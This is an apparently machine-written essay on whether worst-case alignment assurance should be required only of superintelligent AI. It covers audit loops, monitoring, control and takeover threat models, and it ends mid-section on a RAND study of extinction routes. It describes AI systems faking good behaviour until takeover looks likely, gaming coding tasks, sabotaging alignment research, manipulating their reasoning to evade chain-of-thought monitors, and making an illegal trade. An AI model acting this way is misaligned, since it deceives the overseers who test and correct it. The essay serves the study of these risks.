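# Requiring worst-case alignment assurance only for superintelligent AI

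## What worst-case assurance is and when it would be needed

AI alignment is the work of building AI systems whose goals match what their developers and users intend. A misaligned system might give false answers or cheat on its tasks. If it were capable enough, it might also gain control that people could no longer reverse, which writers on AI risk call takeover. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) divides the concern about takeover into two claims, that superintelligent AI agents might become powerful enough to disempower humanity and that they might be motivated to do it. He asks his audience to keep these claims separate. A person can doubt that AI will ever have such power and still agree that its motives would matter a great deal if it did.

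Before people rely on an AI, they need evidence about how it will behave, and they can require different levels of assurance. Typical-case assurance is evidence that an AI behaves well in the situations it normally meets, with failures rare enough to find and fix. Worst-case assurance is evidence that an AI will not cause an unrecoverable disaster in any situation it could meet, including ones where it would gain by misbehaving. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a plan closer to typical-case assurance for the first AI systems of roughly human generality. Developers would give top priority to safeguards that let them correct course if they found they had built or released a misaligned model. They would not have to show beforehand that this could never happen.

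Proponents of a late threshold would require worst-case assurance only once AI is vastly superhuman, because they think weaker systems could not defeat human institutions.

### Three levels of capability

Human-level AI does most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person, though it may be faster and exist in many copies. Modestly superhuman AI is better than the best people at many tasks, but experts can still largely follow and check its work. Superintelligence is so far beyond people in nearly every field that they can no longer check its work unaided. Carlsmith's definition of superintelligence instead requires AI to be far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where such superiority is possible, while *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, also counts economic and military capacities.

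The borders between these levels are vague, mainly because ability is not one quantity. An AI can be brilliant at code and mediocre at running a business, and Carlsmith expects systems short of superintelligence to be strongly superhuman in some important fields. Whether people can check an AI's work also depends on the time and help they have. A proof that takes a mathematician a month to follow is checkable if somebody has the month, a good tool, or another AI to help. The number of AIs matters as well, and Carlsmith finds it unclear how much advantage a real superintelligence would have over a large population of fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better than people.

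Safety arguments already depend on these borders. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for a "slightly superhuman" AI that does research inside an AI company. They assume that the AI is not extremely superhuman when they argue that it could not manipulate its own training and that its surroundings leave it little room to do damage. The tasks they have in mind would take people 5 to 15 days of work, which gives an idea of scale. But success at tasks of that size is only loose evidence about whether an AI could tamper with its training, so a developer could cross the border without noticing.

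### One failure in a million

Suppose a company's AI takes a billion actions a year and one action in a million goes wrong. It then fails 1,000 times a year. If staff can undo every failure (a payment to the wrong supplier, a deleted file that has a backup), the company may sensibly decide to pay for the repairs. Now suppose that one failure in a thousand is a disaster that nobody can undo. The failure rate is the same, but the AI now causes an average of one disaster a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is about 63%.

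Better engineering could lower the rate, but someone would have to show that it had worked. In this example an unrecoverable failure happens once in a billion actions. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that, a tester would need about three billion trials with no such failure, which is as many actions as the AI takes in three years.

Real tests are much smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that safety evaluations of language models typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. A thousand trials would catch a one-in-a-million failure about one time in a thousand. To forecast rare failures from small tests, Jones and colleagues estimated how probable a harmful answer was for each query, rather than recording only whether one occurred. They then extended the trend among the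 ten riskiest queries to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

That improves typical-case assurance, but it assumes, as Jones and colleagues state, that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. This may be close enough to true for accidents, but it fails if the AI itself chooses when to misbehave.

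### Failures that wait for an opportunity

Carlsmith compares an AI to an employee wondering whether to steal from her company's payment system. She weighs how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid getting caught. Her chance of success matters as much as any of these.

Suppose an AI values loyal work at 80, a successful grab for power at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. If it simply maximizes expected value, it will try to take power only when it puts its chance of success above 80%. It would behave perfectly in tests where it put that chance at 5%, then try to take power once the chance reached 95%, with no change in its goals. (Carlsmith assumes only that AIs give more weight to likelier outcomes, not that they calculate this strictly.) If this AI and a trustworthy one would both pass every test,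 no number of passes makes it more likely that testers have the trustworthy one.

Developers can't safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to seize power, because if it fails they don't get to try again. They have to infer how it will act on dangerous inputs, where going rogue could succeed, from its behaviour on safe ones. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". If the AI fakes good behaviour on the safe inputs, the evidence is misleading. The problem also grows with capability, because fewer inputs are safe. Testing a weak model in a chat window is harmless, for example, but it may not be if the model is a superb manipulator.

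Carlsmith does not think the inference is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon without being able to rehearse the whole mission safely. He also requires an AI to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every one that anyone could imagine. Worst-case assurance in this sense is still very demanding.

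### Origins of the distinction

The two standards predate today's AI agents. Researchers ordinarily train a machine learning system on one set of data and test it on another. DeepMind (2019) pointed out that this reveals average performance, and that developers also need acceptable performance in the worst case. The concern then was mostly about bugs.

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano brought the distinction into the debate about advanced AI. He separated low-stakes alignment, where only average behaviour over many actions matters, from high-stakes alignment, where a few of the worst actions could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues restate his formal version, in which ρ is the largest loss any single decision can cause and k is the number of decisions the AI makes before developers can retrain it. A setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.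 For example, if no decision can lose more than $1,000 and developers retrain after every 10,000 decisions, the AI can lose them at most $10 million before they correct it. Given a perfect training objective, the total shortfall against an aligned system over T decisions is of order ρk√T, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows. Developers can therefore let the AI make mistakes and train them away. This reasoning doesn't apply if a single decision could destroy civilization, because ρk is then no longer small.

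Christiano's division soon shaped practical research. Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher, credited Christiano with the division in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). The interview discusses *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), which separately requires that a model perform well on average and that it never fail catastrophically. Because very low failure rates are hard to measure, the paper proposes substitutes, such as how much effort an attacker needs to find a new input that makes the model fail.

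Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, asks when it is reasonable to assume that whatever can go wrong will. He finds several good reasons and complains that people conflate them. A cryptographer, for example, assumes an eavesdropper on every line, however common eavesdroppers are, because a method that survives this assumption will also work in easier conditions. The reason most relevant to AI is that something may be "optimizing against" you. If ten clever people searched an unaligned AI's proposals for hidden traps, Shlegeris expects that the AI would find a trap they missed. He therefore rejects the argument that things will probably be fine because only a small share of possible actions would be devastating. A hostile AI needs only one such action within its reach. The share does matter when nothing is selecting for the bad actions. His example is the training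 process, which does not select for dangerous models, so if half of the models it could find were aligned, developers would have an even chance of getting an aligned one.

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues applies Christiano's low-stakes idea to a near-future AI researcher. The AI works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. Training continues throughout. The argument allows for a small rate of errors, but Buhl and colleagues assume that the AI might coordinate these errors to do as much harm as possible, rather than make them at random, and they ask how many bad actions a disaster would take. They do not believe that anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, and they acknowledge that theirs fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors are enough to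 cause a disaster and retraining comes too late.

### When the standard should change

If the case for typical-case assurance is that people can repair the damage, the standard should change when they no longer can. Carlsmith offers a clear test for when that happens. He calls an AI's option dangerous if taking it would have a real chance of gaining the AI power that its designers and users never intended. People can guard against such options by closing them off, for example with security and monitoring, or by shaping the AI's motivations. At some point they may accept that dangerous options are open and rely at least partly on the AI's motivations to keep it from taking them, a condition Carlsmith calls "vulnerability to motivations". His example is an AI that could hack its way out of its developer's systems, but that the developer trusts not to.

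Escape from one company is bad, but people might recover from it. The condition becomes global when the AI's choice could permanently end humanity's control. In a later essay, Carlsmith distinguishes AIs that are in a position to disempower humanity, and that people rely on to choose not to, from AIs that have no such option. He calls the stage at which AI can already do a lot for safety but lacks this option the "sweet spot". Counting failures makes sense while AIs lack the option, but once they have it, a single choice can permanently disempower humanity, and no record of past behaviour contains a sample of that choice.

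Carlsmith does not demand perfect motives. He thinks writers on alignment have paid too much attention to AI that people could trust with any option and any amount of power, and too little to the mix of limited options and decent motives that keeps most people well behaved. People need evidence that the particular AI will reject the dangerous options it will actually have.

His test also doesn't specify a level of capability. The result depends partly on security and monitoring, so a careless developer might be at the mercy of a model that a careful developer could use safely. A threshold at superintelligence fits the test only if AI below that level, even in many copies, could not overpower human institutions (the relative-power premise). If this premise is false, people could come to depend on the good will of AI well before it is superintelligent.

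This dependence grows gradually as the AIs' chance of success rises, as more routes to power open up, and as takeover requires fewer AIs and less coordination among them. These differences matter in the calculation above. An AI with a slim chance of success has to want power badly before an attempt makes sense, and its dislike of failure helps deter it. If an AI is nearly certain to win, a slight preference for winning is enough, and with many routes open it can probably find one that none of its scruples forbids. People should demand stronger evidence as this dependence grows, starting before takeover is easy.

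Others would switch to worst-case assurance earlier, for example once an AI can deceive strategically, because an AI that games its tests and retraining undermines the methods people use to find and fix failures. Shlegeris's reasoning supports an early switch, because his trigger is an AI that works against its overseers, whether or not it could defeat them.

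## The case for requiring it only of superintelligence

The relative-power premise does not by itself show that people should wait for superintelligence before they require worst-case assurance. An AI too weak to take over could still spoil the preparations for one that isn't. In full, the argument for a late threshold has five premises:

1. AI below superintelligence cannot take over, even in many copies.
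2. People notice its failures and correct them.
3. The window between human-level AI and superintelligence is long enough to prepare.
4. Methods for worst-case assurance do not exist yet, and human-level AI can help make them.
5. People can tell when superintelligence is near.

If all five premises are true, typical-case assurance is enough for now, and people should require worst-case assurance only once AI is vastly superhuman. Few writers defend the whole argument, and some of the best support for one premise comes from people who doubt another.

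The conclusion also assumes that superintelligence needs the stricter standard, because an AI with bad goals would look for the rare cases in which it could do damage. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) contrasts this with Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is slow on its worst inputs but which programmers use because its average performance is excellent.

### Why the argument needs every premise

A rule that applies only to superintelligence comes too late if AI below that level can take over. The other premises matter even if it can't. If people fail to notice weaker AI's mistakes, AI that helps build its successors could pass its faults on to them, by accident or on purpose, and the first superintelligence would have problems that nobody knew about.

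If the window lasts only a few weeks, developers will reach superintelligence without the required assurance, and will have to either stop until the missing research is done or break the rule. *The Problem* gives one reason to expect a short window: multiplying an AI's computing power by ten sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips, so AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long.

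The premise about methods has two parts. The first is that good, practical methods aren't available yet. If they were, there would be little reason to delay using them. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that nobody yet knows how to align models whose actions people no longer understand. The second part is the hope that human-level AI will help. If it can't, waiting for it gains nothing, and the late requirement may become a permanent ban. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that general guarantees are unavailable even when people can specify what they want from an AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that alignment research by AI agents could produce badly misleading safety cases even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage it.

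A requirement that starts at a certain level of capability also depends on somebody noticing when AI reaches that level. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), expects no distinct moment when AI becomes generally capable, and thinks people may recognize the change only in retrospect, as they do a recession. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable AI is as it overtakes people in more respects.

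The argument needs all five premises to hold, so it can be doubtful even if each one is plausible. If the premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be only 33%. At 90% each, it would be 59%. The premises are probably not independent, though. Slow and steady progress would lengthen the window, make mistakes easier to correct and make superintelligence easier to see coming, so the chance that all five hold may be much higher than these figures.

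Being wrong about one premise would also be worse than being wrong about the other. People lose time if human-level AI turns out to be no help with safety research, but they may lose everything if it turns out to be able to take over, so an 80% chance that it can't take over is not very reassuring.

### The strong and weak forms

In the strong form of the late threshold, developers would provide no worst-case assurance before superintelligence and would leave even the research until human-level AI could do most of it. In the weak form, people would do the research now and require the results later.

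The strong form depends much more on the window and on help from AI. *Success without dignity* describes a similar two-stage scenario, in which people first make roughly human-level AI safe and then use it to reduce the danger from less careful developers. According to the essay, the first stage could be trivial or "fiendishly hard". If it is hard, there may be no trustworthy AI to do the difficult research that the plan leaves to it.

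Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, wants AI to do much of the alignment research. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he gives four reasons for people to work on the hard parts now. AI will take over research gradually, so people may still have much of the work to do when the hard problems arrive. An AI that does the research has to be aligned, which may require solving some of those problems first. People who have never worked on a problem will find it hard to tell an AI what they need or to judge its answers. A race between developers may leave no time to do the work later. Hubinger doesn't say society should delay the requirement, so he supports only the research half of the weak form.

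Barak adds that good methods take time to spread. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that data has not changed, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. If safety methods spread this slowly, a last-minute discovery would not help much.

The weak form is easier to defend for these reasons. But if AI below superintelligence is able to take over, the requirement would start too late, even if research began early.

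### Correcting mistakes with "bumpers"

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, which the alignment researcher Sam Bowman wrote in April 2025, gives the most careful defence of the premise that people can find and fix failures. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Bowman writes about early AI that matches human experts in at least some key fields.

Developers begin with a model pretrained on a very large body of text and train it further to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points they audit it with several methods in parallel. They might inspect its internal representations, or prompt it outside its usual role as an assistant to see whether it reveals something it otherwise would not. If an audit turns up a warning sign, they look for the cause by searching the training logs and data, or by comparing saved versions of the model to see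 when the behaviour began. The diagnosis can be rough, but it has to be good enough to suggest a fix, because a change that only hides the first warning signs leaves the fault in place.

The developers then rewind the training as far as they need to, change it and try again. Once the model appears well aligned, they release it gradually and keep monitoring it. If they see a serious warning sign at this stage, they go back to look for causes. If the same failures keep returning, Bowman wants them to change plans and explain as best they can why alignment looks intractable. Anthropic had already done something like this on a small scale. Partly trained versions of its Claude 3.7 model showed signs of gaming their coding tasks, and adjustments to the training partly fixed the problem.

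Bowman thinks, though he isn't certain, that the warning signs will probably stop after a fairly small number of rounds of this loop, and that a model that reaches this point is very likely to be aligned.

Bowman doesn't trust any single audit method either, so he relies on about six. If six methods each missed 30% of dangerous models, and their misses were independent, fewer than one dangerous model in a thousand would get past all six. That figure depends heavily on independence, and a model that could reliably recognize tests might fool several methods at once. Bowman thinks this would be very hard for a model at roughly human level. It would have to plan harm without showing any sign of it in its written reasoning or internal features, and tell real opportunities to do harm from many artificial ones, while people spot-checked its work. In a first test of the idea, *Pre-deployment auditing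 can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) identified all three models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic, but they needed a human auditor's help and had not trained the models to hide.

Bowman's own main worry is that repeating the loop makes passing the tests weaker evidence of alignment. Each time developers find a problem, retrain and test again, they select for models that pass, whether because they are aligned or because they evade the audits. The risk depends on how often training produces a misaligned model, which nobody knows. Suppose the audits never reject an aligned model and miss one misaligned model in 100. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 1% of the models that pass will be misaligned, and developers will need about two attempts on average to get one that passes. If 99% of attempts produce a misaligned model,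 about half of the models that pass will be misaligned, and developers will need about 50 attempts on average. So the more attempts fail before one passes, the more likely it is that the passing model is misaligned.

This calculation assumes that each attempt is independent. Developers would improve their odds from one round to the next if they understood what went wrong, but if they merely trained away whatever the audits detected, they would make the audits less effective. Bowman thinks that an excellent set of bumpers might survive thousands of rounds, but that a set of only two or three could fail within a handful.

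Bowman says the plan also has an upper limit. If systems become substantially superhuman at reasoning, existing alignment methods will probably work less well and the loop may never converge. If they become substantially superhuman at reasoning about AI safety, they may find ways around the bumpers that no human tester would, so convergence would be weaker evidence of alignment. He expects capability tests, human testers' attempts to get past the bumpers, and warning signs from earlier models to show when developers are approaching this limit, though he says estimating it is "not trivial". He hopes AI will be doing much of the safety research by then.

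This resembles the late threshold, but Bowman regards sabotage by human-level AI as a serious danger, because these systems will carry out the first important alignment research on their own. If they are misaligned, people will at best lose the use of their best tools. At worst, people will trust the AIs, which will undermine the research in ways that people fail to notice or undo. An AI too weak to defeat an army might still do this by falsifying some experiments.

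Bowman argues that, whatever level of confidence developers can realistically reach in the near future, they will reach it more easily with bumpers than by first trying to build a deeper science of alignment. He leaves open how confident they should be before they use a system, and he does not claim that bumpers provide all the assurance society ought to want. A proponent of a late threshold must also argue that this level of confidence is good enough, which is a judgement about acceptable risk.

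### Learning from failures

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the safety organizations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, is more optimistic. In November 2025 he argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* that the tools developers already have "will probably suffice". His main reason, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, is that people can fail at alignment many times and still be all right, because no new model will gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough of a lead in power to overcome everyone else). He cites the capital a new model requires, the relatively slow improvement during training, and the smoothness of progress so far. If he is right, each new model will be only a little more capable than the one before it, and people can use the older one to supervise it.

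Garriga-Alonso also thinks today's models behave better than one would expect from the classic arguments about AI risk. In one well-known test, an AI trading agent made an illegal trade on inside information after its colleagues put it under pressure. He reads this as an attempt to do what the managers wanted but would not say. He cites a result in which the rate of such behaviour rose to nearly 100% when the instructions clearly called for it and fell to nearly zero when they clearly ruled it out. He suggests that an AI with secret plans of its own should have been harder to steer.

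Critics can reply that all these failures came from AI that had no chance of winning, and that an AI waiting for its chance can have the same harmless record as a trustworthy one. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects trouble particularly when AI goes from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because the range of things it could do, including hiding its actions, expands radically at that point. If he is right, evidence from weaker AI becomes less reliable at about human level, well before superintelligence.

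Garriga-Alonso anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that today's models may be too weak to take over, but they are also too weak to hide their scheming in their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Nobody, he added, had seen them scheming to take over the world in that reasoning. This absence is better evidence than good behaviour alone, since an AI waiting for an opportunity would presumably have to think about it at some point.

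It is unclear how long this evidence will last. Hubinger thinks researchers have met only the easy version of the problem, because today's misaligned models put their bad reasoning where anyone can read it. By September 2026, Pachocki was reporting that OpenAI could rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought, because its models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning and much smarter even when they didn't write any out. One reader of the forum version of Garriga-Alonso's essay suggested that an AI might not seek power until it was capable enough to see what power was good for, just as a chess program steers towards good endgames only once it can tell which ones are good.

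Garriga-Alonso's argument is strongest for small steps between models whose reasoning people can still read. It is a weaker answer to Bowman's worry, because a model doesn't need a decisive advantage to corrupt its successors' training. Garriga-Alonso called himself only "fairly convinced", and he later added to a footnote on insider trading that his remark there was naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post".

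### The cost of requiring it too early

If a government required worst-case assurance for every advanced AI tomorrow, no developer could provide it. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic staff spent about six months and consulted hundreds of people to assess whether Claude Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe through sabotage. Their report of about 60 pages examined nine representative routes to disaster and concluded that the risk was very low. Bowman still doubted that they could rule out rare failures in which something in the context makes the model act out of character, so they couldn't provide very high assurance. They also couldn't rely on the model being too weak to cause harm, because current models, he said, can "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring.

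A strict rule would have kept this model off the market, and probably every stronger one since. People would have gone without whatever good the models did in fields such as medicine and science, and would have learned less about safety. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of progress. If transformative AI arrives in a single jump, people can only practise for it by treating weaker systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI did this in 2019 when it held back GPT-2, an early language model. If AI instead improves through a series of systems, people can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI now holds this view and concludes that deployment helps safety. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion because it earns its money from deployment, but experience with Claude 3.7 and similar models gives it some support.

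The most important loss from an earlier requirement would be AI's help with safety research. If developers may not use human-level AI until they have worst-case assurance, and can't develop worst-case assurance without human-level AI, they are stuck. A rule that binds only some developers also gives an advantage to those who ignore it. Bowman partly had this in mind when he wrote that developers can't count on being able to wait for a full understanding of alignment. Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI, though he warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness. Waiting for alignment could also distract from more ordinary work. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* recommends investing now in institutions that can withstand the harm AI does, on the grounds that a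 solution to alignment may never come.

Whether these drawbacks are too great depends on how much an early requirement would reduce the danger. Let D be the share of what people could gain from a good future that would be lost to the delay, and let r be the amount by which the requirement would lower the probability of losing that future. Ignoring everything else, the requirement is worth having if r is greater than D. For example, if the delay would lose 1% of the future's value, the requirement would have to lower the risk by more than one percentage point.

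If AI below superintelligence can't take over or corrupt its successors, r is close to zero and even a short delay isn't worthwhile. But people who have become more optimistic about AI still see a lot of risk. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even with no further progress on alignment, from 40–50% to 5–8%. His estimate doesn't separate out the risk from human-level AI, which one would need to estimate r.

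The argument that an early requirement would be too burdensome is also weaker against gradual rules. A government could require outside audits, good monitoring and a detailed assessment like the one for Claude Opus 4 without requiring proof that nothing can go badly wrong. A late requirement would be just as burdensome if nobody could meet it when superintelligence arrived. Proponents have to expect that methods for meeting it will have improved by then, so this argument depends on the premise that human-level AI can help develop them.

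### Public statements about superintelligence

OpenAI came close to endorsing a late threshold in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), which called it obvious that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". The company wanted minimal additional regulation for AI at about the capability level of the time, including almost all uses of it. It was less clear about what should happen between these two levels. The requirement was about deployment, so read literally, it would let a company build superintelligence and study it internally before having the required assurance. But OpenAI also raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as AI approached the ability to improve itself, which could happen before superintelligence.

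By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for more safety requirements, and for them to apply sooner. Pachocki wrote that AI can become very dangerous without matching people in every ability, as long as it surpasses them in enough. He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he wanted mandatory safety standards for continued development. Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules based on capability. They would apply to the handful of labs that build the most capable systems and spare startups and researchers far from the frontier. He also wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement by AI until it can be done safely. A strict condition on self-improvement could apply while AI is still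 at human level, since self-improvement might begin then.

The other prominent example is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement has more than 70,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that its varied supporters also include the political strategist Steve Bannon.

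The signatories want to prohibit development, which goes further than OpenAI's condition on deployment. The text specifies who would have to be convinced before the ban is lifted, but not what evidence would be enough. A good average record would be unlikely to persuade most scientists that superintelligence was safe, so in practice the condition probably amounts to something like worst-case assurance.

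The definition of superintelligence also matters. The preamble to the statement refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it more loosely as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. An AI could meet the looser definition by a small margin and still produce work that experts can check, which would make it only modestly superhuman. A ban based on that definition might therefore take effect before a late threshold would.

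The statement is poor evidence that its supporters are unconcerned about weaker AI. The preamble lists economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and threats to national security among the dangers, and weaker AI could contribute to all of these. In Hardin's announcement, Jon Wolfsthal, a former US National Security Council official, says nobody should release artificial general intelligence, a term often used for AI at roughly human level, until its developers know that it can't escape human control. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said in December 2025 that companies need to make their AI systems "millions of times safer" and that this won't happen without regulation. In a US poll that the institute published with the statement, 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and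 73% supported robust regulation of AI.

Proponents of a late threshold have to show both that superintelligence needs exceptional assurance and that weaker assurance is enough for every system below the threshold. Signing the statement commits someone only to the first claim.

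## Why human institutions might withstand human-level AI

The best argument for the relative-power premise is that intelligence is only one source of power. People already run the large organizations, courts, armies, power stations and chip factories, and they will have AI of their own. Several writers who make this argument think it also applies to superintelligence.

### One clever mind against a society

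Katja Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that humans are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries. She is disputing the common argument that humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence, and that anything more intelligent would therefore dominate humans. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American owes this almost entirely to the accumulated work of a society rather than to his own intellect.

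An AI as clever as one person would then have roughly one person's share of power. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace therefore estimates that anyone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to invent even better weapons alone is wrong by a factor of about 100,000. The cleverest people also don't run the world, and she cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Grace points out that the range of human ability is often wide, in response to the objection that people are too alike for this to reveal much. Chess programs, for example, reached amateur level in the 1950s but world champion level only in 1997.

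This is good evidence about one AI but much weaker evidence about many AIs working together, because a society's advantage over an individual comes from numbers and shared knowledge, and AI can have both. Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. She also thinks the outcome depends on the total amount of AI labour. In her view, AI equal to slightly more than one von Neumann probably couldn't take over, and AI equal to a million human civilizations probably could. How many copies of a human-level AI would be enough to take over is a separate question. In some fields, an AI slightly better than the best person is also better than everyone combined. For example, a problem that no single mathematician can solve may also be too hard for all of them working together.

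Societies have experience living with organizations more capable than any individual. Grace restates the standard argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI" and finds that most of it still fits. Corporations seek power, pursue goals that differ from the public's and do things no individual could, yet people mostly keep the resulting problems under control. An obvious objection is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order or call a journalist. Grace answers that the argument for AI risk must then include this difference. It can, and the difference matters because a company staffed by copies of one AI might have nobody inside it who objects.

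Governments also control some expert institutions without matching their expertise. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives the example of central banks, whose independence works partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. This check requires overseers who can monitor, contest and override the bank's decisions, and a superintelligence might leave them unable to do any of these. Experts can still follow most of what a human-level AI does, so the same check could work for it. This is one of the few arguments that supports both halves of the late threshold, because it gives reasons to worry less about AI below superintelligence and more about superintelligence itself.

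This argument depends on overseers keeping up with the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a gap, G = C_AI − C_control, between what AI systems can do and people's combined capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Control may survive a growing gap if there was enough margin to begin with, but it can also fail before AI surpasses people at everything. For example, an AI might finish a task before any expert had looked at it, even if an expert could have followed every step.

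### Limits outside the machine

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, proposing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people treat AI like electricity and other powerful general-purpose technologies. They distinguish capability, what an AI can do, from power. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarizes their view, people and organizations will keep most of the control in a world with advanced AI, and people will spend a growing share of their jobs working with AI and controlling it.

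Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They write that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and that a long chain of decisions lies between a more capable model and any effect on society. Many limits on an AI's power are outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are plain. They think controlling AI without aligning it is possible, doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough.

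Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests. Both skills bear directly on whether AI could take over. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends more on tools than on biology, and that good teams already get nearly all the accuracy the available data allow.

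Even if a human-level AI could not talk people into acting against their interests, it may not need to do so to gain power. It could offer a business partner a good contract or a politician useful advice, and both would be better off for accepting.

Grace lists money, social standing, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty as other sources of power. An AI may have none of them. Its owner collects the payment for its work. An employer who can't tell what an AI wants also has a reason to prefer a person with good software, at least if the AI isn't much better.

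People can remove these limits themselves. A company that gives an AI agent its passwords and a budget has removed two of them, probably because this was profitable, and the AI didn't have to defeat anyone. Grace imagines eloquent AIs pleading that they are an oppressed minority, and people giving them power in response. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits are "(and should be)" external, and they call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction, so it depends partly on people following their advice. They concede that AI's social effects are hard to foresee. Many people predicted that AI would manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor say hasn't happened, and few predicted that chatbots would feed some users' delusions.

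Their view also gives little support to a special rule for superintelligence. They regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and they expect external limits on AI to hold even if it learns to improve itself. Their 2025 judgment that developers were nowhere close to self-improving AI now looks dated, but their argument doesn't depend on it. They describe a world with far more advanced AI than existed when they wrote, and they don't claim to know what comes after it. Someone who wants to require assurance only for superintelligence can use their reasons for not worrying about earlier AI, but needs a separate reason to expect the limits to fail later.

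### Chips, electricity and human hands

AI runs on chips that people make, in buildings that people maintain and supply with electricity. An AI that wrecked the economy would soon run out of spare parts. This dependence is a strong reason to doubt that a human-level AI could get rid of people. A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested a version of this argument.

Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, and set aside whether it would want to.

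If an AI somehow launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the result would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team worried more about pathogens. One that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the world. But the team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed almost everyone it reached, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The AI would still have to find and kill the people in communities that had isolated themselves.

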